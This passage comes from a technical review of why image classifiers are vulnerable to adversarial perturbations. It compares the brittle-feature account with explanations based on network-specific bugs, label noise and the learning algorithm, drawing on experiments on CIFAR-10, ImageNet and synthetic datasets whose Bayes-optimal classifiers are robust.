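to the loss. If Cs is 10, this is about 0.2, and if Cs is 1.1, it is 120. For a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction, because the two distances then agree. The class centres do not appear in the formula. The loss here measures how improbable the altered point is under the model, so the result says less about misclassification than the two-coordinate example does.

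They also work out what adversarial training would learn, using a slightly relaxed version of the problem. It keeps the true class centres but replaces each variance s by

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's limit. The extra terms matter most where s is small, so the classifier treats the brittle coordinate as much noisier than it is. If 1/λ is 0.1 in the example above, the weights become about 2.3 and 0.9. The perturbation needed at a class centre rises from 0.2 to 0.97, and the error rate rises from 0.2% to 1.9%. The direction in which the classifier is most sensitive also turns towards the line that joins the class centres, from 79 degrees away to 14. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this is why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

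In this model the fragility comes from the data, because the Bayes-optimal classifier is fragile and making a classifier more robust lowers its accuracy. But Ilyas and colleagues also describe a similar dataset on which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss still produces a fragile classifier there, because using a brittle feature helps to lower the loss, and only adversarial training finds the robust one. Both datasets contain useful, non-robust features, but in the second a classifier can ignore them without losing accuracy. Finding such features in photographs therefore does not show whether the photographs or the training method causes the fragility.

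### Visible features that leak into the labels

Small shifts in robust features could also explain the result with random targets. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature but can shift it. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is at first unrelated to the label. The attack then moves it towards the value that matches the label on every image, so it averages 0.1 on images labelled "cat" and −0.1 on those labelled "dog". A network could use this slight difference to learn to tell real cats from real dogs, without any brittle feature.

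Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that leaked robust features alone give a small amount of test accuracy. One of Ilyas and colleagues' controls suggests that this leakage is not negligible. They chose targets at random and made the perturbations for the adversarially trained network, which should mostly change robust features. A new network trained on the resulting data reached 25.2% test accuracy.

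Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed-rule dataset partly for this reason. Its visible features correlate strongly with the wrong class, and a shift of 0.1 cannot undo that correlation. This is a good reply, so 43.7% is the figure to rely on for CIFAR-10.

The figure varies a lot between datasets. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated both versions with several types of attack. Their results on correctly labelled test images include Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes:

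| Dataset | l2, random | l2, fixed rule | l-infinity, random | l-infinity, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 61.4% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% |

On MNIST with l-infinity attacks, the fixed rule lowers accuracy from 89.1% to about chance. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because under the fixed rule the network also learns a wrong answer for every visible shape. Still, the evidence for predictive brittle features is much stronger for photographs than for handwritten digits.

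### Copying another network's rule

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the experiment also works without adversarial perturbations. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images that were all labeled incorrectly, and it still generalized to the original test set. The wrong labels came from a model's errors, which can be informative. Suppose a moderately accurate model labels a horse on grass as a frog because many frog pictures have green backgrounds. A new network trained on this error can learn to associate green with frogs, which will often help it classify real photographs.

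The relabelled adversarial examples may just let the new network copy the source network. A linear classifier with d input values can be recovered from its answers on about d + 1 random points. Engstrom and colleagues answer that deep networks are far too flexible for that, and cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet from its predictions on random noise. The new network also can't be copying weights, because the experiment works across architectures. If it copies the source network's features instead, they say, that is what they hypothesized. Features that didn't help classify new photographs would not have produced an accurate copy.

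*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the same result without assuming that any brittle pattern predicts the label. Natural images can be pictured as points on a flat sheet. The network's decision boundary runs almost along the sheet, dipping slightly below each cat and rising slightly above each picture of guacamole, and the network classifies everything above the boundary as a cat. An attacker can push a cat to just below the boundary, where the network labels it guacamole, or push a picture of guacamole to just above the boundary, where the network labels it a cat. A new network trained on these altered images with those labels has to put its boundary between the same places as before, so it classifies the original images correctly. But the up-and-down direction carries no information about natural images, because they all lie on the sheet.

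This picture shows that a network can copy a useful rule without using a predictive brittle feature. It doesn't show that this happens with photographs, where the new network also has to correctly classify images that neither network trained on.

### Why two-layer networks learn from perturbations

Kumano and colleagues prove that copying works in a simple case. They consider a network with one hidden layer, two classes, gradient flow that runs forever, and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another. An earlier theorem shows that such a network classifies a new image z by the sign of

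Σ λₖ yₖ ⟨xₖ, z⟩,

where xₖ is a training image, yₖ is its label, λₖ is a positive weight, and ⟨xₖ, z⟩ measures the overlap between the two images. The most effective l2 attack on this rule adds or subtracts the same vector for every image, namely the weighted sum of all the training images, each with the sign of its label. It looks like noise to people, but it summarizes the whole training set.

The rule a new network learns from the relabelled images then has two parts. One comes from the original images with their new labels, and the other is the source network's rule multiplied by a positive number that grows with the perturbation size. If the labels are random, the contributions to the first part mostly cancel. For a test image that overlaps slightly with all N training images in d dimensions, the first part is at most of order d/N and the second of order d/√N. With enough images, the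 second part is much larger, so the new network gives the same answers as the source network.

Real images do not meet these conditions, because 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each cannot be as close to mutually perpendicular as the theorem requires. The perturbation size the theorem allows also shrinks as the training set grows. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same researchers, covers any data distribution, perturbation size and training time, but needs very wide networks. The required width grows at least as fast as d², which is more than nine million for CIFAR-10, although about 100 neurons were enough in experiments on artificial data. The hidden weights of such wide networks barely change during training, which makes the analysis tractable. A one-step perturbation is again a signed sum of training images plus a remainder that matters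 less as d grows. The two networks agree on a test image if the image is far enough from both decision boundaries and two explicit sums over the training data have the same sign.

These theorems explain the experiment, but they weaken it as evidence that the data contain predictive features, because they do not require the labels to be predictable. In one test, Kumano and colleagues trained the source network on noise with random binary labels, then added its perturbations to fresh noise. A new network trained on 10,000 such examples, each with 10,000 dimensions, recovered about 99% of the original labels. The original data contained no predictive pattern, robust or otherwise. Learning from perturbations therefore shows that the perturbations carry the source network's rule. Evidence that this rule uses real features of the classes has to come from accuracy on new images, which the CIFAR-10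 experiments provide.

The theorems also do not show whether the patterns are brittle. Kumano and colleagues say they do not consider this, and a signed sum of training images could well be a robust feature. They add that their analysis covers only patterns in the raw pixels, while deep networks build more abstract ones. That difference may have affected their CIFAR-10 results. When they added a deep network's perturbations to noise instead of photographs, a new network trained on the resulting images scored about 10%, which is chance. They suspect this happened because noise is too unlike natural images.

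Even if all these objections are right, CIFAR-10 contains patterns that small perturbations can change, that ordinary networks use, and that help to classify new photographs. This does not show that every accurate learner would use them. Ilyas and colleagues originally wrote that the existence of such features is enough to keep models vulnerable unless training explicitly discourages their use. Engstrom and colleagues more cautiously allow that only certain architectures may be able to learn them.

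### Brittle features that mislead on unaltered photographs

A feature that helps on average can still give the wrong answer on particular images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, without any attack. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially against l2 perturbations of up to 1. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of the photographs and the robust one alone on 4.3%, which gives the ordinary network a lead of 5.7 percentage points in accuracy. If brittle features explain these disagreements, they help the ordinary network on more photographs than they hurt it, but they still cause it to misclassify many.

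Zhang and colleagues call the 4.3% "jammed" and attribute the errors to misleading fine detail. When they blurred the jammed images by filtering out high spatial frequencies, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. The same filter lowered its accuracy to 85.1% on images that both networks had classified correctly. Some of the recovery is due to how the images were selected, because the ordinary network had misclassified every jammed image and its score could only improve. Two ordinary networks would also disagree on some photographs, so comparing such a pair would show how much of the 4.3% is related to robustness.

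The effect of the fine detail seems to depend on the image underneath, not on the detail alone, as with the CIFAR-10 perturbations on noise. When Zhang and colleagues transferred the detail from jammed images to photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the ordinary network predicted the label it had wrongly given the jammed image only 0.17% of the time.

Which images are jammed also depends on small changes in framing. Cropping 2% from the edges freed 738 of the 2,140 jammed images and jammed 873 others. This turnover would be expected if many of the images were borderline cases, but the ordinary network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 52%, which is high for a choice among 1,000 classes.

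Across 17 robust networks, the jammed share stayed between about 3% and 5%, but the jammed images differed from network to network. For two different architectures, typically less than 15% of the images jammed for either were jammed for both. The overlap should be much larger if the photographs alone determined which brittle patterns mislead a network. Borderline cases would also lower the overlap, but the result fits Engstrom and colleagues' concession that what a network learns from the data depends on its architecture.

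## Adversarial examples that use no predictive feature of the data

Some adversarial examples, called bugs, exploit a flaw in one trained network rather than the brittle but useful patterns that ordinary networks use to classify new photographs. If such flaws caused most of the fragility, better training could remove them without discarding any useful information.

### Attacks that fool a single network

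Nakkiran found a way to search for these flaws directly. The gradient that an ordinary targeted PGD attack follows probably picks up real features of the target class. For example, an attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and had the attack minimise

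L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class),

where f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the ten others, and L is the loss. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other ten on the right one. A change that makes the picture look more like a plane to all the networks raises the second term, so the attack tends to avoid it.

The table gives success rates for targeted attacks, including on a new network that was not one of the ten.

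| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Modified attack, l-infinity limit 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, l2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Modified attack, l2 limit 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, in which the visible shapes indicate the wrong class and only the perturbations indicate the right one. With ordinary l-infinity perturbations, the new network classified 23.7% of real test photographs correctly. With the modified ones, it classified only 2.5% correctly and chose the class suggested by the shapes 75.9% of the time. Crawford and colleagues later repeated the experiment with random targets, so that the shapes could not mislead the network. Accuracy fell from 62.0% with ordinary perturbations to 11.3%, about chance, with non-transferable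 ones. This result shows more clearly that the new network found almost nothing useful in those perturbations.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can be bugs and say they never meant to claim otherwise. Ilyas and colleagues also write that Nakkiran's examples "do not exploit non-robust features". They maintain that useful brittle features cause at least part of the vulnerability, so fixing bugs will not fully remove it. That seems right, but it leaves open how much bugs and brittle features each contribute.

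One of Engstrom and colleagues' supporting arguments depends on which attack is used. They reason that if PGD leaked only a little predictive information into the images, a new network trained under the fixed rule would still rely mainly on the shapes. In their experiment, the network relied mainly on the perturbations. But in Nakkiran's run with ordinary l-infinity attacks, the new network relied more on the shapes, following them on 40.4% of test images and the perturbations on 23.7%. The perturbations still carried useful information, since 23.7% is well above chance.

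### Fragility from wrong labels

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no brittle features, on which ordinary training still produces a fragile network. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (pixel values of 1) or all black (pixel values of −1). Random noise shifts each pixel by up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels identifies the true color of every image, and no l-infinity perturbation smaller than 0.9 can change its output.

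Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fit 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 could then change the network's prediction on almost every test image. When Nakkiran instead stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

Any learner that memorizes the wrong labels will have some of this fragility. Two white images never differ by more than 0.2 at any pixel, so if a network has learned to call one mislabelled white image black, every other white image is within 0.2 of a point that the network calls black. A single memorized mistake therefore lowers the greatest possible robustness margin for white images from 0.9 to 0.2. The further drop to 0.01 depends on how the network behaves between its training points. Nakkiran attributes it to the steep changes in output that a network needs to fit the wrong labels. Memorizing these labels also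 requires the pixel noise, because without it all white images would be identical and no network could give them different labels.

Theorists had already described the same mechanism. According to *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018), a classifier that fits noisy labels exactly misclassifies a small region around each mislabelled example, and as the dataset grows, these regions end up arbitrarily close to every input. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) showed that label noise can make a classifier vulnerable even while its test accuracy stays high. It also found that adversarially trained networks do not fit some mislabelled training examples and some unusual but correctly labelled ones. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proved that fitting uniformly random label noise guarantees vulnerability once the sample is large enough, but its experiments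 suggest that natural labelling mistakes do less harm.

Label noise is probably not the main problem on CIFAR-10. The best ordinary classifiers agree with 99.5% of the test labels, so random mistakes in those labels must be far rarer than one in ten. Training images with different labels differ by at least 54 brightness steps at some pixel, so memorizing a wrong label does not by itself guarantee an adversarial example within 8 steps. Any effect of label noise within 8 steps would have to come from how the network classifies points between the training images.

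Engstrom and colleagues cite the black and white images as further evidence that the dataset matters, because networks stay robust on them without label noise or overfitting. That is true, but stopping training early also restores robustness, even with the noisy labels. The example does show that networks can be fragile without a brittle feature in the underlying distribution.

### Measuring how often attacks change shared features

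Crawford and colleagues tried to estimate how many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and averaged their output probabilities. If f̃ is this average, x the original image and x′ its adversarial copy, their score is

JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The divisor ρ is the average JS distance between unaltered images of the original class and unaltered images of the class that the attacked network now predicts. A score near 1 means the attack changes the other networks' output about as much as replacing the image with a real one from the new class. A score near 0 means their output barely changes, so the attack has probably found a bug in one network.

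For example, suppose the four networks on average give clean cats a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and clean dogs the reverse. An attack makes the attacked network classify a cat as a dog. If the other networks still give the altered image an 88% probability of being a cat, the score is about 0.04. If they give it 30%, the score is about 0.75. A score of 0.10 corresponds to about 84%, so the other networks' predictions have hardly changed for images that score below this.

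Crawford and colleagues checked this with data augmentation. They had trained their networks on images with random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes, which encourages a network to use patterns that survive such changes. A perturbation made of those patterns should survive them too. When they applied the same random changes to ordinary PGD images with a limit of 16/255, 95.1% kept their target label. Only 3.9% of the images made with Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to their original label. This supports the distinction without relying on the other four networks, because the check uses only the attacked network. However, it compares two extremes. Ordinary PGD may also push images further past the decision boundary than an attack that must satisfy four other networks at once, which would make the ordinary perturbations harder to undo.

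The table shows the scores for successful attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

| l-infinity limit | Score below 0.10 | Score below 0.05 | Score below 0.01 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 51.4% | 23.1% | 66.5% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 32.3% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 10.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

At 1/255 most successful attacks look like bugs, and at 8/255 almost none do. But more attacks succeed at larger perturbations, and the number that look like bugs rises before it falls. The network's clean accuracy was 94.1%, so scores below 0.10 correspond to roughly 18 of every 100 test images at 1/255 and 36 at 3/255.

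Changing shared features takes a larger perturbation. Crawford and colleagues measured the size needed by following the gradient of the other four networks until the image fooled the attacked one. The average l-infinity size was 0.013 (a little over 3/255), which fits the shift in the table. For an adversarially trained network it was 0.051 (about 13/255). At 8/255, 36.6% of successful attacks on that robust network scored below 0.10, compared with 3.5% at 32/255. For an ordinary network trained on house numbers, the share fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

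The 0.2% at 8/255 describes the examples that PGD finds, not the share of the network's vulnerability that is due to bugs. At the same limit, Nakkiran's attack fooled a ResNet-18 with 98.6% success using perturbations that almost never transferred. So bugs seem to exist near almost every image, even though PGD rarely finds one when the limit is large enough for it to change shared features. Removing the brittle features would probably leave such a network vulnerable.

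Networks trained from different random seeds share an architecture, a loss function and an optimizer as well as the training data, but the measure attributes everything they have in common to the data. If the shared training setup produces the same flaw in every run, the flaw will transfer and the measure will classify it as a feature of the data. For instance, networks trained on the black and white images could memorize the same wrong labels and misclassify some of the same regions, even though the distribution has no brittle feature. Conversely, a predictive pattern that only one run happened to learn would look like a bug.

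Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is likely to fail for some architectures and datasets, particularly where training runs vary a lot. Low scores are therefore more informative about the cause of non-robustness. They are good evidence that an attack exploits something peculiar to one network, whereas high scores show only that similarly trained networks have the same weakness.

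### The missing robustness of robust datasets

If brittle features caused most of the fragility, a network trained on images without them should be robust. Ilyas and colleagues made a robust dataset by filtering CIFAR-10 through an adversarially trained network, and training on it seemed to confirm this prediction. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger perturbations, using l-infinity attacks.

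| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 3/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The robust dataset helps a lot at 3/255. At 8/255 it is no better than the non-robust dataset, while adversarial training still gives 61.6%.

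Some of the robustness that researchers measured in networks trained on such datasets was an artifact of the attack they used. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained a small convolutional network on a robust dataset and measured 52.9% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, which includes attacks that do not need gradients, accuracy fell to 0.0%. The network had become so confident about the images it classified correctly that its loss was almost flat around them, so the gradient gave PGD no useful direction. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored only 31.5% under PGD but still reached 26.2% under AutoAttack.

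Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that the earlier test left out data augmentation. When they added random flips, crops and color changes, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.3% to 12.8% at an l-infinity limit of 4/255, and from 8.2% to 20.8% at an l2 limit of 0.5. The 20.8% figure is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues originally reported at the same l2 limit. Changing only the data can therefore make an ordinarily trained network somewhat more robust, but still far less robust than adversarial training does.

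### Whether brittle features are useful to other learners

Li and colleagues conclude from the gap that vulnerability does not come from the data alone, and that defenders must also address the model. They also question whether brittle features are real features. They argue that predicting the label does not make a feature real, because an attacker can stamp a meaningless mark on the training images of one class and a network will learn to use it. They propose that a real feature should be useful to several kinds of learner.

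Li and colleagues tested this with four kinds of learner, one of which was ordinary supervised training. The other three learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning matches different views of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and a diffusion model removes added noise. After training each learner on a robust or non-robust dataset, they trained a linear classifier on its internal representation and measured accuracy on the test set. They divided this by the accuracy the same kind of learner reached with the original images, and took the lowest ratio among the four.

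| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

Brittle features extracted from the other learners also helped most in the kind of learning they came from. Perturbations made with a contrastive model, starting from noise, gave 60.0% accuracy in contrastive learning but 18.7% in supervised learning and 10.1% in masked image modelling. Li and colleagues therefore call brittle features "paradigm-wise shortcuts".

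The results are convincing evidence that different learners pick up different brittle patterns, but less convincing evidence that those patterns are not real. In the non-robust dataset, the pattern that matches the label is a faint perturbation on a picture of something else, and training without labels does little to preserve it. In masked image modelling, for example, a faint perturbation hardly affects how well the learner fills in the missing patches. The pattern could therefore predict the class of new photographs very well and still disappear from the representation before the linear classifier is trained. The ratio of 0.307 on CIFAR-10 is also well above the slightly more than 0.1 that guessing would produce.

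Adversarial examples made for one supervised network transferred well to other supervised architectures but poorly to a contrastive network with the same architecture as the first. Part of this difference seems to come from the attack rather than the features. Attacking a contrastive model by maximising the contrastive loss lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack on the same model, which pushed the image's representation as far as possible from the original, lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

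Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, found brittle patterns that did not help even in the original task. They attacked classifiers that separate drones from everything else, gave the altered images random target labels, and trained new classifiers on them. With one of three pretrained networks, the new classifier did no better than chance even on fresh images altered in the same way. However, these attacks changed pixels by at least a quarter of the brightness range, which people can easily see, so the result is weak evidence about the small perturbations in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

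### Why brittle features return

Crawford and colleagues explain the gap differently. They first considered whether bugs could cause it, since a dataset without brittle features might not protect against flaws in individual networks. If bugs were the cause, most successful attacks on a network trained on the robust dataset should have low scores. At 3/255, 40.3% scored below 0.10, but at 8/255, where adversarial training still leads by about 60 percentage points, only 9.6% did. Most attacks at 8/255 changed features shared by other networks trained on the same dataset.

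So brittle features had apparently come back. To check, Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on the robust dataset as the filter for another round. If that network had learned robust features, the new images should have resembled the class they were labelled with. Instead, they mostly looked like their random starting images, as the images in the non-robust dataset had.

Crawford and colleagues suggest that this happens because an adversarially trained network builds its robust features out of many brittle ones. An image that reproduces a robust feature then also contains its brittle parts, which a network trained in the ordinary way can use separately. On this view, the features a network learns depend on how it processes the images as well as on the dataset.

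This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that the model has a separate weakness that robust features don't protect against. But the two explanations differ less than they seem to, because the four comparison networks used to compute the score all learned by supervised training. A shortcut that appears only in supervised learning would therefore receive a high score and count as a data feature. Since attacks transfer poorly between kinds of learner, many of the same adversarial examples would probably score lower if the comparison networks were trained in other ways.

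Both explanations also attribute part of the non-robustness to the learning algorithm. The adversarially trained network could classify the original photographs fairly robustly, and the filtered images preserved the activations it used for classification. Yet ordinary training on the filtered images produced a network that failed at a perturbation size of 8/255. The training account predicts this kind of failure, but the experiment cannot establish that account, because the filter may have left brittle patterns in the images that are more useful for classification than the robust ones.

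## Training on datasets whose best classifier is known to be robust

Richardson and Weiss generated images from a known probability distribution so that they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier and measure its robustness. If that classifier is robust but a network trained on the same images is not, the network's fragility comes at least partly from how it learns. This method avoids a problem with filtering photographs through a network, where researchers cannot be sure which brittle patterns remain.

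### Images with a computable best classifier

Richardson and Weiss started with the MNIST digits and with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". For each class they fitted a mixture of factor analyzers, a model that describes the images of a class as points near many flat sheets in pixel space. To draw a new image, a computer picks one of the sheets at random and calculates

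x = μ + Az + η.

Here μ is the image at the centre of the sheet, and z is a short list of random numbers, ten for faces and six for digits. The matrix A converts these numbers into a change to the whole image that stays within the sheet. The last term, η, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, which moves the image slightly off the sheet. Many flat sheets together approximate a curved surface. Each class of digits had 25 sheets, and each class of faces had one sheet per thousand photographs.

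The model also gives the probability density of any image under each class. When the two classes are equally common, the Bayes-optimal classifier picks the class with the higher density, and it classified these images with 100% accuracy. The generated faces are a little blurry but close to real ones. Averaged over five attributes, networks trained on them were only about 5 percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real photographs.

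### When the best classifier is robust

Richardson and Weiss prove that the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust if the off-sheet noise σ is small and equal for both classes, the sheets have the same spread, and the two classes' sheets are far apart. With very little noise, this classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest sheet. If sheets from different classes are always at least d apart, almost every image then keeps its label under any perturbation shorter than d/2. The number of pixels does not appear in the result.

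They call such datasets symmetric. In an asymmetric dataset, one class varies much less than the other in some direction, and the best classifier can be fragile. As the thinner class's variance in that direction approaches zero, almost all of its images end up arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary.

An example in two dimensions shows the difference. Suppose classes A and B have the same horizontal distribution, with A centred at height 0 and B at height 1. If both have a vertical standard deviation of 0.01, the Bayes-optimal boundary is at height 0.5, and a typical point must move by 0.5 to cross it. If B's vertical standard deviation rises to 0.5 while A's stays the same, points of B occur at almost any height, while points of A still lie very close to 0. The Bayes-optimal classifier then assigns A only the band between heights of about −0.035 and 0.034, so a push of 0.034 is enough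 to change the label of a typical A point. If A's standard deviation shrinks to 0.001, a push of 0.004 is enough. Moving the boundary back to 0.5 would make A robust again but misclassify 16% of B, compared with less than 1% under the Bayes-optimal classifier.

Symmetry guarantees that the best classifier is robust only up to half the distance between the sheets, so the classifier can still be fooled by small perturbations if the sheets are close together. The two-coordinate example based on Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian model is symmetric in this sense, but its two classes lie along lines only 0.2 apart. The generated faces are much better separated. In the male and female dataset, an image was on average 6.2 from the nearest sheet of the other class, and fooling the Bayes-optimal classifier took an average l2 perturbation of 3.3, roughly half that distance.

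Richardson and Weiss also made asymmetric versions by adding a component with strong noise (σ = 0.5 instead of 0.01) to each class. The perturbation needed to fool the Bayes-optimal classifier then fell from 3.3 to 0.9 for male and female faces, and from 3.0 to 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6. For the faces, an average perturbation below 1.5 is almost invisible, while one of about 3 visibly changes the picture.

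### What different learners found

Richardson and Weiss then trained several learners on 15 symmetric datasets, 12 of faces and three of digits. The convolutional networks reached 98% to 100% accuracy. For comparison, they trained two types of support vector machine (SVM). A linear SVM uses the flat boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel classifies a new image by comparing it with stored training images, giving less weight to those at a greater Euclidean distance, so its boundary can curve.

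The table gives the average l2 perturbation needed to change each classifier's answer on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Bayes-optimal | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

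Richardson and Weiss conclude that the networks were vulnerable on all 15 datasets. The evidence is much stronger for faces than for digits. On these three face datasets, the network withstood only about a quarter of the perturbation that the best classifier did. On the two pairs of digits, it withstood 62% and 70%, similar to the RBF SVM's results on faces.

The linear SVM was the most fragile learner, even though its training objective explicitly favors a large margin. It can only draw flat boundaries, and the best boundary for these images is curved. It still classified every test image correctly on all 15 datasets, so its score is a feature that predicts the label perfectly but that a small perturbation can reverse. The symmetric datasets therefore contain useful, non-robust features, and the networks may well have used similar ones. These results are consistent with that part of the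 feature account, but they contradict the claim that a learner needs such features to be accurate, because the Bayes-optimal classifier is just as accurate without them.

Changing the network's size or the amount of data did not make the networks noticeably more robust. Richardson and Weiss varied the number of filters in the first layer from 4 to 32, tried networks of up to about 20 layers, and trained on up to a million generated images. The network was also fragile on a simpler task, in which each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face with 49,152 pixel values. The best boundary for this task is a flat plane halfway between the two faces. Unlike Nakkiran's black and white images, this dataset had no wrong labels to memorize.

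They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that rewards a network for classifying the original image correctly and for giving the same answer on an altered copy. A parameter sets the weight of the second goal. Only one of the settings they tried produced a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than the Bayes-optimal classifier and the RBF SVM. So adversarial training can lose accuracy even when the most accurate possible classifier is robust. This weakens the argument that the accuracy lost on photographs must come from giving up useful features.

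### Why a second learner is needed

The networks might also be fragile because they were trained on too few examples, as in Schmidt and colleagues' model. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a family of datasets on which this problem is extreme. Every coordinate of an input except the last is randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. A classifier that uses only this number is always right but easy to fool. A classifier that applies the arbitrary rule is both accurate and robust, but learning the rule requires training on nearly every combination.

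Prach and Lampert's construction uses 23 coordinates for 50,000 training examples. The first 22 coordinates have about 4.2 million possible combinations, so the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Prach and Lampert prove that every learner then has a robust accuracy below 51% on average over the family, where guessing gives 50%. The training method is therefore not to blame for fragility on such data.

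The RBF SVM's robustness, if real, rules out this explanation for the symmetric faces. The SVM learned a fairly robust rule from a finite set of images, while the networks stayed fragile even when trained on up to a million.

### How fair the comparison is

The RBF SVM was less accurate than the networks on most of the 12 symmetric face datasets, averaging 95% overall and only 86% on "brown hair". Lower accuracy cannot explain all of its robustness, though, because on "eyeglasses" the SVM and the network both reached 100% accuracy, and the SVM still withstood perturbations more than twice as large.

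The attacks are a more serious problem. Richardson and Weiss attacked the networks with the Carlini–Wagner method, a strong attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, but attacked the SVMs with simple gradient steps. They repeated some of the SVM tests with the stronger attack and got similar results. However, they set no limit on the perturbation, so a good attack should always succeed, even if it has to turn the picture into one of the other class. On "eyeglasses", the attack on the RBF SVM failed for 22% of the images, which suggests that the search got stuck. The averages in the table leave out these failures, and the SVM may be less robust than the averages suggest.

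The choice of settings also favoured the SVM. Richardson and Weiss used the fastest-fading votes that still gave high accuracy, and they report that an RBF SVM whose votes fade too slowly is fragile, like the linear one. According to Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), other researchers had found SVMs with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel to be fragile.

Yadav and colleagues addressed both problems in a broader test comparing SVMs and related kernel methods with fully connected and convolutional networks. They chose settings for clean accuracy alone and used both a strong gradient attack and a gradient-free one. Kernel methods were consistently more robust than ordinarily trained networks. The gap reached 40 percentage points on multiclass tasks and 70 on binary tasks, at nearly the same clean accuracy. For a typical Fashion-MNIST image, one kernel method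 withstood larger perturbations than an adversarially trained, fully connected network. Some of these kernel methods also fit their training data almost perfectly, so close fitting does not by itself make a classifier fragile.

Richardson and Weiss tested only one family of convolutional networks, so another architecture might learn the robust rule, such as a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that early claims about transformers' robustness often came from comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Under strong PGD attacks, transformers' robust accuracy also falls to nearly zero, and with matched training, convolutional networks do as well or better. Those tests used ordinary images, whose best classifier is unknown, but they give little reason to expect transformers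 to do better on the symmetric faces.

Results on symmetric datasets may also not carry over to real photographs. Richardson and Weiss made the noise equal across classes, but in a real dataset one class may vary much less than another in some directions. Prach and Lampert found directions in CIFAR-10 that contain only a tiny part of the images' variance but still allow good non-robust accuracy. A learner that uses these directions becomes more accurate but also fragile, as the feature account predicts.

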